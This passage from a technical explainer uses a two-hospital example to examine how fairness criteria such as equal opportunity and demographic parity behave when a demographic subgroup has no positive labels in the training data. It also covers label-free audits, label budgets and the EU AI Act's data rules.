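Suppose the first hospital uses a model that flags patients in group A=0 who have a shadow on the scan and marks everyone in group A=1 as healthy. An auditor might compare accuracy, the true positive rate (the share of ill people the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags).

| | Source, A=0 | Source, A=1 | Target, A=0 | Target, A=1 |
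|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 100% | 89% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 0/0 | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On the source data, the model has perfect accuracy and no false alarms for group A=1, so an auditor looking for a badly served group would pick A=0. But at the second hospital, the model misses all 150 ill patients in group A=1.

**Equal opportunity** requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups:

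P(flagged | Y=1, A=0) = P(flagged | Y=1, A=1).

**Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates, as equal opportunity does, and also equal false positive rates. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that equal opportunity is limited in practice because measuring it requires labelled examples of true positives. The first hospital has these only for group A=0. Its data contain no ill patients from group A=1, so that group's true positive rate, the number of ill patients flagged divided by the number of ill patients, is zero divided by zero.

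An analyst could replace the undefined value with zero, but then the classifier could close the 80-point gap only by finding fewer ill patients in group A=0. If the analyst instead leaves the value out, only one group remains, so every classifier passes. In either case, a training algorithm cannot use the constraint to improve predictions for ill A=1 patients.

The problem remains even if the model applies the same rule to both groups. Suppose it flags anyone with a shadow on their scan. Its false positive rate in the source is then 10% in both groups, which looks fair. But its true positive rate in the target is 80% for group A=0 and 40% for group A=1, because diseased patients in group A=1 are less likely to have a shadow. The source records alone are not enough to calculate the 40% rate.

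Experiments that only make a group smaller can understate the harm of removing all its positives. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), heavy underrepresentation of a group in the training data changed true positive rates only slightly. A smaller random sample of a group usually still includes both labels, so the model can learn to tell them apart, which it can't do from that group's data if the positives are missing.

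Testing on biased data can also make a fairness correction look better than it is. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software that adds a chosen bias to training data and then tests the model on both biased and unbiased data. In one demonstration, a correction seemed to improve the model as the bias grew, but the model improved little on unbiased data.

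### What demographic parity would do

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, regardless of the true labels. The hospital can therefore calculate it on the source data, even though that data has no ill A=1 patients.

Suppose a classifier uses only the shadow and the patient's group, and must satisfy demographic parity on the source data with as few errors as possible. It does best by flagging the 210 patients in group A=0 who have a shadow, which is 30% of that group, and 90 patients in group A=1, also 30%. This produces 180 errors (40 missed cases and 140 false alarms), compared with 200 if it flagged nobody.

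In the source data, all 90 flags in group A=1 are errors whichever patients receive them, so the labels give no reason to choose patients with a shadow. If the classifier chooses at random, it will find 45 of the 150 ill A=1 patients at the second hospital. If it flags everyone with a shadow first and assigns the remaining flags at random, it will find 80. Either way, it will raise 105 false alarms among healthy A=1 patients. The constraint helps some ill patients, but how many depends on which patients the classifier flags, and the source data do not determine that.

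The benefit would disappear if the source had 400 healthy A=1 patients instead of 300. Flagging 30% of them would cause 120 false alarms and bring the total to 210 errors, while flagging nobody would still cause 200. The best classifier that satisfies demographic parity would therefore flag nobody and miss every ill patient in both groups.

Parity on the source also does not guarantee parity on the target. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under conditional invariance, the share of a group that a fixed classifier flags is

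illness rate × true positive rate + (1 − illness rate) × false positive rate.

The two error rates stay the same, but the illness rate can change. The classifier that starts with the shadows flags 30% of each group in the source, but 17% of A=0 and 37% of A=1 in the target. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap between the shares of each group flagged grew from almost zero to over 20 percentage points as illness rates shifted.

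Forcing demographic parity on the target would not be a good solution either. At the second hospital, 10% of A=0 patients and 30% of A=1 patients are ill, so even a perfect classifier would violate parity.

### When a few positives remain, equal opportunity can help

Fairness constraints are much more promising if the source still has some ill A=1 patients. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can then make a classifier more accurate as well as fairer.

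In the model, group A=1 makes up a share r of the population, and each group has its own best classifier. Both classifiers label the same share of their group positive, and both are wrong about any given person with probability η < 1/2. Each positive A=1 record then stays in the training data with probability k, regardless of the person's features. All other records stay.

If k is small, ordinary training marks everyone in group A=1 as negative. Among the A=1 people whom the best classifier would mark as positive, a share 1 − η are positive and a share η are negative before any records disappear. Afterwards, only a share k of the positives remain, which leaves (1 − η)k positives for every η negatives. With η = 0.2 and k = 0.1, that is 0.08 positives for every 0.2 negatives, so marking all these people as negative makes fewer errors than marking them as positive.

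Equal opportunity blocks this shortcut. A classifier that finds no positives in group A=1 must also find none in group A=0, where the data are complete and the extra errors are costly. The best classifier itself still satisfies the constraint, because positives disappear at random and its true positive rate does not change. With unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

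(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k − η] > 0.

The first term is the best classifier's gain in group A=0 from marking some people as positive instead of nobody. The second is the same gain in group A=1, which can be negative. With r = 0.3, η = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the terms are 0.42 and −0.036, so the gain in group A=0 easily outweighs the distortion in group A=1.

As k approaches zero, the condition becomes η < (1 − r)/(2 − r). If the groups are equally large, the best classifier must be wrong less than a third of the time. If group A=1 is a quarter of the population, the limit is three sevenths. The method can therefore work with any share of positives above zero.

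The constraint does not work when k is zero, although the inequality may still hold there. The true positive rate in group A=1 has k in both its numerator and its denominator. For any positive k the two cancel, so losing records does no damage. When k is zero, the rate is 0/0 and the constraint has no meaning, so Blum and Stangl require k to be above zero. When k is small but positive, the few remaining positives contribute almost nothing to the training loss, but they are the only records that can be used to check whether the classifier finds positives in group A=1.

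Blum and Stangl also examine demographic parity, which fails in a simple case. Suppose half of each group is positive, half of the positive A=1 records disappear, and the best classifier makes no mistakes. It then marks half of group A=0 as positive but only a third of the remaining A=1 records, so demographic parity rules it out.

Data can also lose positives through mislabelling, such as when doctors record some ill A=1 patients as healthy. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier under a similar condition, but equalized odds cannot, because it counts a correct flag on a mislabelled patient as a false positive. If doctors mislabelled every ill A=1 patient, the data would contain no A=1 positives, just as if those patients had gone elsewhere, and equal opportunity would again be undefined.

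### Later limits on the recovery result

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where the best classifier is less reliable for some people than for others, provided its error probability stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half.

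For arbitrary data and any type of classifier, the guarantee is much narrower. The best classifier must not change when the label probabilities change slightly, and the group's positives and negatives must stay in the data at nearly equal rates. If the classifier tolerates changes of up to 5%, the two rates can differ by only about 5%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover data in which one of these subgroups is empty or nearly empty.

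Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. These conditions are met when labels have no errors, no matter how many positives disappear, which conflicts with Blum and Stangl's example. The example is safer to rely on because it is easy to check by counting.

Bias can also build up, for instance when each model's decisions determine who enters the next dataset. If half of a group's positives disappear in each round, about one in a thousand remains after ten rounds. Sharma and Deshpande show that when each round also removes some of the group's negatives, the fairness constraint eventually stops recovering the best classifier.

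The guarantees assume unlimited data, so Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data the method needs. They simulated people with three features, put a fifth of them in the minority group and removed varying proportions of that group's positives. They trained a logistic regression under equalized odds, which has the same guarantee as equal opportunity in this setting.

| Training records | Agreement with the best classifier |
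|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

These are averages over all levels of bias. With 300 records and 90% of the minority's positives gone, the model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of minority cases. This is unsurprising because only about three positive minority records would remain, so the true positive rate measured on them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even with 3,000 records, the unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of the positives were missing.

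The constraint also failed to recover the best classifier when the two groups had different proportions of positives, even with 30,000 records, because that classifier violated equalized odds. The second hospital has the same problem, since its two groups have illness rates of 10% and 30%. A few ill A=1 records would make equal opportunity measurable there, but the theorem would still not apply to the hospital.

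### Residual unfairness after an adjustment

A fairness adjustment can also fail when the training data contains every combination of demographic group and label. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the inequality that remains in the full population after an analyst makes a classifier fair on a selected sample.

Suppose 1,000 people in group A=1 would repay a loan, half with a credit score of 0.9 and half with 0.6. In the past, the bank approved all 500 with the higher score but only 100 with the lower one. A new rule that requires a score of 0.8 would approve only half of the 1,000, but it would approve 500 of the 600 who appear in the bank's records, or 83%. If the rule for group A=0 also approves 83% of the reliable borrowers in the records, the bank seems to offer equal opportunity. But if the bank was never so strict with group A=0, the true approval rates for reliable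 applicants are 83% in that group and 50% in group A=1.

Kallus and Zhou prove that this happens whenever past decisions gave one group less benefit of the doubt in this way. The adjustment then disadvantages the group that the old policy treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on records of police stops in New York. Their model predicted whether a search would find a weapon, and an equal-opportunity adjustment ensured that it would target 11% of the innocent people stopped in each racial group. They then estimated these rates for the city's whole population.

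| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted |
|---|---|
| White | 11% |
| Black | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% |
| Other | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 20% |

Equalized odds narrowed the range only slightly, to between 15% and 22%. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped had the same other recorded characteristics as everyone else.

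Kallus and Zhou correct for this by reweighting the records to match the target population. In the loan example, each of the 100 low-score borrowers would count as five people. The rule would then approve 500 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which matches the true approval rate of 50%.

This requires information about the target population's features. It also requires that, among people with the same features and group, the outcome does not affect who enters the data. A bank that approves loans using only the recorded features meets this condition. The hospital example does not, because A=1 patients go to the specialist clinic instead when they are ill.

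Even if the hospital ignored that problem, it would have no records of ill patients with A=1 to reweight, so the corrected true positive rate would still be 0/0. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead corrects the true positive rate by a ratio of real to observed positives. This correction has to assume that the share of observed positives is not zero, which excludes the same case.

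### Which fairness guarantees carry over to the target

Asiaee and Aryan prove that, under conditional invariance, a classifier's true and false positive rates in each group are the same in the source and the target. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity at the first hospital should therefore satisfy it at the second, even if illness rates differ. When ill A=1 patients are missing from the source, only three of the four rates carry over. The missing one is the true positive rate for A=1, which is needed to check equal opportunity.

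The second hospital can work out the fourth rate if it knows θ, the share of its A=1 patients who are healthy. Rearranging Asiaee and Aryan's formula for the flagged share gives

true positive rate = (share of A=1 flagged − θ × false positive rate) ÷ (1 − θ).

For a rule that flags everyone with a shadow, the formula gives (0.19 − 0.7 × 0.10)/0.3 = 40%, which is correct. But if the hospital had only the shadow to estimate θ from, it would get 0.9 instead of 0.7, because no anchor set exists, and the formula would give 100%. An auditor would conclude that the rule finds every ill A=1 patient but only 80% of ill A=0 patients, and might try to help the wrong group.

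Singh and colleagues prove that some assumption about fairness is unavoidable, even where accurate predictions need no correction. In their example, the outcome is a number that depends on a feature X and the group A in the same way in both populations, so a predictor that is accurate in the source is also accurate in the target. But in the target, X is higher by an unknown amount γ than in the source for everyone in group A=1.

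Suppose an analyst wants both groups to have the same average prediction, and chooses X − A. In the source, X is one unit higher on average in group A=1, so subtracting A makes the average predictions equal. In the target, the average predictions differ by γ. The source contains no information about γ, so the analyst cannot choose a predictor that is sure to be fair in the target.

For each fairness condition, Singh and colleagues list an assumption that solves the problem. For demographic parity, the chosen features must have the same distribution within each group in both populations, which an analyst can check without labels. For equal opportunity, the same must hold among the positives in each group, which requires target labels to check. Even a fully labelled target would not be enough here, because the source has no ill A=1 patients to compare with those in the target.

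Their method also requires that the probability of the label given the chosen features stays the same. It looks for a set of features that meets both requirements, then trains a classifier on them with a fairness constraint. In a test on data from about 24,000 patients, they made female patients scarcer in the source and removed some laboratory results from the target. The method reduced the fairness violation by 47%, with a 0.8% loss on a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. A missing subgroup breaks the requirement on label probability if the model uses group membership as a feature.

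A few labelled records from the target can make fairness easier to transfer. In *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019), a method that used 50 such records reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups from 3.8 to 2.0 percentage points in one test, but the results varied between runs by almost as much as this reduction. For the second hospital, the useful labels would be those of ill A=1 patients. A random sample of 50 A=1 patients would include about 15 who are ill.

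### Correcting the population before adding a constraint

Some apparent benefits of fairness constraints come from a poor baseline. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* shows this with census data on income, where women made up 5% of the training data and half of the target. Demographic parity raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. But giving women's records more weight, without a constraint, raised it to 77.5%, so demographic parity was 1.3 points less accurate than the better baseline.

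The order also makes sense for a missing subgroup, but the paper's correction does not, because it assumes that each group's illness rate stays the same.

Applying the correction anyway would harm A=1 patients. The first hospital's data are 30% A=1 and the target's are 50%, so each healthy A=1 record would get a weight of 1.67. In a model that uses only the shadow, the predicted probability of illness would fall from 67% to 57% for patients with a shadow and from 5% to 4% for those without. The correct probabilities for A=1 patients are 63% and 22%, so the correction would make both predictions less accurate.

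A hospital with a missing subgroup would first have to recover the predictions another way, for example by subtraction with a trustworthy θ. It could then measure equal opportunity on the target, but it would still face a hard choice. With the correct probabilities and a threshold of one half, the classifier flags only A=1 patients with a shadow, whose probability of illness is 63%. A=0 patients with a shadow are just below the threshold, at 47%. The classifier therefore finds 40% of the ill patients in group A=1 and none in group A=0, so accurate predictions reverse the original inequality.

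Lowering the threshold to 40% would flag everyone with a shadow and raise the true positive rate in group A=0 to 80%, twice the rate in group A=1. To bring group A=1 up to 80%, the hospital would also have to flag two thirds of the A=1 patients without a shadow. False alarms among healthy A=1 patients would rise from 35 to 245. Or it could flag only half of the A=0 patients with a shadow, which would equalise the rates at 40% by missing 20 more ill people. Both options satisfy equal opportunity. A better test for the disease in group A=1 would narrow the gap without adding false alarms or missing more ill people.

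## What should be checked before the classifier is used on the target population?

A hospital can do most of the checks below before it labels any target patients. The checks start with a table of counts and take progressively more work.

### Count label by attribute, then ask why a cell is empty

The first hospital should count the records for each combination of label and attribute, separately for its training, validation and test sets. If it combined records from several places, it also needs a table of these counts for each place, because the merged table might show 40 ill A=1 patients when all 40 came from one clinic with its own scanner.

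Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Sex, two ethnic groups and five age bands give 20 groups and 40 cells, some of which may be empty by chance. A cell that contains patients can also have gaps. For example, group A=1 may have ill patients but none over 60. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) describes a method that searches for readable rules, such as an age range combined with a cholesterol range, under which two groups have unusually different outcomes. The method could direct an analyst to the over-60s, but it needs labelled people from both groups in that range, and it does not show whether the difference comes from the disease or from the way the hospital collected its records.

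An outside illness rate, such as one from a disease registry, helps show whether chance could explain the absence of a subgroup. The first hospital has 300 A=1 records, none from ill patients. If 0.5% of such people were ill, a sample of 300 would contain no ill patients 22% of the time. If 5% were ill, that would happen about once in five million samples, so something must have removed the ill patients.

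| Why the cell is empty | Evidence to look for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the group can have the condition | Medical knowledge | The target cell is empty too |
| The condition is rare in the group | Registry rates | The target may have a few cases, and the model will probably miss them |
| Ill patients went elsewhere | Admission rules, staff, referral letters | The target probably has cases, and another clinic may hold records |
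| Doctors recorded ill patients as healthy | Retests of some "healthy" A=1 patients | The healthy records are contaminated |

If a specialist clinic treated the ill A=1 patients, the easiest remedy may be to get their records from the clinic. The hospital should also ask for records of other patients at the clinic, such as healthy A=1 people. Otherwise a model could learn to recognise the clinic's scanner instead of the illness, as the COVID-19 models learned to recognise image collections.

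### Compare the A=1 patients at the two hospitals

The next check is to train a classifier to distinguish the first hospital's A=1 patients from the second's. Ying and colleagues use this classifier, κ(x), in their correction. If the second hospital has no ill A=1 patients and conditional invariance holds, the two sets of patients look alike, so the AUROC on held-out patients should be about 0.5.

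A missing subgroup raises the AUROC, but only slightly, because most of the target's A=1 patients may still be healthy. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the relationship. Here θ is again the share of target A=1 patients who are healthy:

AUROC for source against target = θ/2 + (1 − θ) × AUROC for healthy against ill.

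An AUROC near 0.5 for separating the two hospitals' A=1 patients is not a reason to dismiss the problem. In the blood-test example with low, mid and high readings and an anchor set, the reading separates these patients by hospital with an AUROC of only 0.57 when θ = 0.8, although it separates ill from healthy A=1 patients with an AUROC of 0.87.

The same formula implies that even a perfect test for the disease could not raise the source-against-target AUROC above 1 − θ/2, which is 0.6 if 20% of the patients are ill. An AUROC of 0.9 would mean that at least 80% of the second hospital's A=1 patients are ill or that the features have drifted. For most diseases, drift is the more likely explanation.

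When the AUROC is below the ceiling, it cannot distinguish illness from drift, because slightly higher readings from a new analyser can look just like readings from a group of ill patients. Group A=0 allows a partial check for drift. If conditional invariance holds, some mixture of the source's ill and healthy A=0 patients should match the A=0 patients at the second hospital. If no mixture fits, the features have probably changed, and the change may affect group A=1 as well.

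A good fit is weaker evidence, because a mixture with the wrong proportion of ill patients can also fit well. Suppose the blood test behaves the same way in group A=0, nobody in that group at the second hospital is ill, and the new analyser changes the proportions of low, mid and high readings to 50%, 30% and 20%. A mixture in which nearly a fifth of patients are ill would give 49%, 32% and 19%. With 500 patients, the hospital could not tell these two sets of proportions apart.

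Testing a few patients is more decisive. In the earlier example of drift in group A=1, the subtraction formula wrongly gave patients with high readings a 58% probability of illness. If the hospital tested ten of these patients and all were healthy, it could reject that estimate, because a 58% illness rate would produce ten healthy patients less than once in 5,000 tries.

### Estimate the true positive rate without labels

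The second hospital can count the share of its A=1 patients whom the model flags, and the first hospital can measure the false positive rate on its healthy A=1 patients. With an estimate of θ, the formula used earlier to check equal opportunity then gives

true positive rate = (share flagged − θ × false positive rate) ÷ (1 − θ).

Jain and colleagues prove the same result with the labels swapped, since their labelled examples are positives.

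Suppose the model flags only patients with a high reading. In the example with an anchor set, it flags 20% of A=1 patients in the target and 10% of healthy A=1 patients in the source. With θ = 0.8, the estimated true positive rate is (0.20 − 0.8 × 0.10)/(1 − 0.8) = 60%, which is correct.

In the variant without an anchor set, the model flags 18% of the target's A=1 patients, including half of those who are ill. The standard estimate of θ is 0.85 instead of the true value of 0.80, so the audit overestimates the share of ill patients the model finds as (0.18 − 0.085)/0.15 = 63%.

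The estimate also has sampling error, and dividing by 1 − θ magnifies it. With 300 healthy source patients and 500 target patients, the 95% interval around the 60% estimate runs from about 38% to 82%, even if the hospital knows θ exactly.

Wrong source labels can also distort the estimate. If 5% of the source's A=1 patients labeled healthy are ill, the model flags 12.5% of that group instead of 10%. A hospital that takes θ = 0.8 from an outside survey would then estimate 50% instead of 60%. Jain and colleagues give a version of the formula that recovers the correct 60%, but only if the hospital knows how many of the labels are wrong.

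### Report a range over theta

The overestimate in the variant is systematic. For any model that flags a larger share of the target's A=1 patients than of the source's healthy ones, the true positive rate given by the formula rises with θ. Standard methods return the largest θ that fits the data, which gives the highest true positive rate that fits. *DEDPUL* (2019), a method for positive-unlabelled learning, states that it estimates this upper limit on the class share and that the true share may be lower.

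A hospital should therefore treat the single estimate as an upper limit and report how the result changes with θ. The range for the variant without an anchor set is as follows.

| Assumed illness rate in A=1 | θ | True positive rate | Ill patients missed per 1,000 A=1 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 | 63% | 55 |
| 20% (the truth) | 0.80 | 50% | 100 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 42% | 145 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 26% | 370 |

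The first row of the table comes from the data, but deciding how far down the table to go requires outside knowledge. If registries and medical studies rule out an illness rate above 25%, the true positive rate is between 42% and 63%, before allowing for sampling error. A hospital that needs at least 70% can then reject the model without further work, while one that would accept 40% has some support for using it. A hospital that needs 55% has to collect labels, because 55% falls inside the range.

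### How many labels would settle it?

To estimate a true positive rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 96 ill patients:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96.

A true positive rate of 0.5 requires the largest sample, so using it ensures the sample is large enough whatever the actual rate is. The hospital does not know in advance which patients are ill, so it has to test a random sample of A=1 patients. It needs about 480 people if 20% of them are ill, or about 1,920 if 5% are.

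A smaller sample is enough to expose a complete failure. If 20% of A=1 patients are ill, testing 75 of them would find about 15 ill patients. If the model misses all 15, its true positive rate in this group is almost certainly below 20%.

The hospital can also reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing whom to test. Suppose the model flags 20% of A=1 patients, including 60% of those who are ill. Estimating that 60% to within 10 points would take a random sample of about 460 people. The hospital can get the same precision with about 320 by testing 70 flagged and 250 unflagged patients, then weighting the results by the size of each group. Most of the tests go to unflagged patients because the missed cases are among them. Testing only flagged patients would show how many flags are correct, but not how many ill patients the model missed.

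The diagnosis should come from a definitive test or from a doctor who has not seen the model's score. Otherwise the labels may repeat the model's mistakes.

### Labels compared with unlabelled corrections

An audit can use far fewer patients if they are labeled. In the blood-test example with an anchor set, the label-free estimate used 800 patients and a known θ to get within 22 points. Testing about 95 random A=1 patients to get their labels would give the same precision without knowing θ or assuming conditional invariance.

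Fifty labelled A=1 patients from the second hospital, about 15 of them ill, would usually be too few to train a new image classifier, but they would still improve each of the corrections.

| Correction | What it relies on without target labels | What 50 labelled A=1 patients add |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Ill patients look alike in both groups | A direct look at ill A=1 patients |
| Subtraction | An anchor set and stable features | An illness rate to within about 13 points, with no anchor set |
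| Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) | Illness changes the features in the same way in both groups | A test of the ill patients that CRM infers |
| Support-matching | Training finds the right match | Cases on which to compare settings |
| Generated images | The generator knows how the disease looks in the group | Real images for comparison |

A few labels can reveal a large error in CRM's estimates. From the first hospital's records, CRM estimates that 80% of ill A=1 patients have a shadow on the scan, which would mean about 12 of the 15. The true rate is 40%, so the hospital would probably find about six. If the 80% estimate were right, fewer than one in 1,000 samples of this size would have six or fewer patients with a shadow.

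Labels also help subtraction when an anchor set exists. In the blood-test example, the anchor set gave an illness rate of 20%, with a range of about 10% to 30%. Testing 100 random A=1 patients would narrow the range to about 12% to 28%. Correcting without labels makes most sense when a definitive test is expensive, dangerous or slow, as when a bank would have to wait years to see who defaults.

### Which records to collect for training

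A hospital that can afford more training records has to decide which subgroups they should come from. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied this choice under a fixed budget. They modelled the subgroups as bell-shaped clusters and calculated which small change in the subgroups' shares of the training data would most improve average accuracy across the four subgroups.

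In the model, equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, but they were not the only good choice, since a tenth of all mixtures reached at least 91.8%. Pan and colleagues then tested the calculated changes on photographs of birds, cars and faces and on online comments. From three unbalanced starting mixtures, these changes raised accuracy faster than moving towards equal shares did. The comparison favours their method because they chose starting mixtures where the theory predicted a large advantage.

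The first hospital therefore probably doesn't need as many ill A=1 patients as healthy ones, but it's less clear how few would be enough. Every subgroup made up at least 1.6% of the training data in the experimental grid of 343 mixtures, so the results don't cover the change from having no examples of a subgroup to having some. The theory, like CRM, assumes that the label shifts the features equally in both groups. If the disease may look different in group A=1, the first new records should be of ill A=1 patients, because only their records can show the difference.

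Pan and colleagues did not compare new data with unlabelled corrections, so the comparisons of labels and corrections above are calculations from invented examples, not experimental results.

### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

Many systems let a model abstain, passing a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This works only if confidence is low for the people the model is likely to misclassify. A source model that uses the attribute gives everyone in group A=1 a probability of illness near zero, so it never abstains on them.

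Removing the attribute helps only some of the ill A=1 patients. The model that uses only the shadow gives a 67% probability of illness to patients with a shadow and 5% to patients without one. If the second hospital sends everyone between 20% and 80% to a doctor, the doctor will see 60 of the 150 ill A=1 patients, and the model will clear the other 90. Jones and others (2021) showed that abstention can even widen the accuracy gaps between groups, and *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) discusses their work.

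Octadion and colleagues study conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of labels that can contain "healthy", "ill" or both. A hospital could send patients whose set contains both labels to a doctor. The analyst uses labelled calibration cases to choose a threshold that guarantees that the set contains the true label for a stated share of people, such as 90%. This share is called coverage.

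The usual coverage guarantee for prediction sets is an average over everyone, so coverage for a small group can be far lower. On the Waterbirds photographs, one model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of label and attribute closed most of the gap without retraining. With these thresholds, the worst group's average coverage was 86% to 88% across eight pairings of network and dataset.

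Those thresholds need labelled examples from each combination. For 90% coverage of a group with *n* calibration cases, the method ranks the cases by how badly the model fits their true labels and takes the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With fewer than nine cases, that position does not exist. The first hospital has no ill A=1 patients, so it can keep the guarantee only by including "ill" in the set for every A=1 patient, which means that no A=1 patient could get an all-clear from the model alone.

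Nine ill A=1 patients would be enough to set a threshold, but it would be unreliable. The coverage guarantee holds on average over many samples of nine, and any one sample has a 13% chance of giving coverage below 80%. The nine would also have to resemble the ill A=1 patients at the second hospital.

Until it has enough labels, the second hospital could review the patients who least resemble the source's healthy A=1 patients. In the blood-test variant without an anchor set, reviewing everyone with a mid or high reading would cover 49% of the group and 85% of its ill members. If doctors also test a random sample of the remaining patients, the results can count towards the label budget. Without that sample, the hospital would have no outcomes for the patients the model cleared, which is the same selective labels problem found in lending.

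### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets data rules for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and much diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules and changed the provisions on sensitive data. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

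The data rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

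The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of where it will be used. Developers must also examine the data for likely biases, take measures against them and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

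Article 10 does not expressly require a table of label by attribute. But a developer could hardly claim to have looked for bias and data gaps in the first hospital's data without noticing that none of the 300 people in group A=1 is ill. Counting only groups would miss this, and the data might seem representative because 30% of the records come from that group. The article also lets developers meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. This could fill an empty cell, but it can also create one, as the COVID-19 collections show.

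Looking for an empty cell may require sensitive data. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data, as an exception, to find and correct bias. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, like the second hospital, and extends to other AI systems, but Article 4a does not require a search for bias in these cases. It is in a part of the Act that already applies, so developers can rely on it before the data rules take effect.

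*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows organisations to process sensitive data to correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reported that two EU data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep this limit. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin and health data, but not sex or age. An organisation may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the task. It must delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

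Article 4a also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties. If A is ethnic origin, this appears to rule out pooling the two hospitals' patient records to train κ(x), unless the hospitals have another legal basis for sharing them. For the label-free audit, the first hospital only has to calculate the model's false positive rate on its own healthy A=1 patients and send that number to the second hospital.
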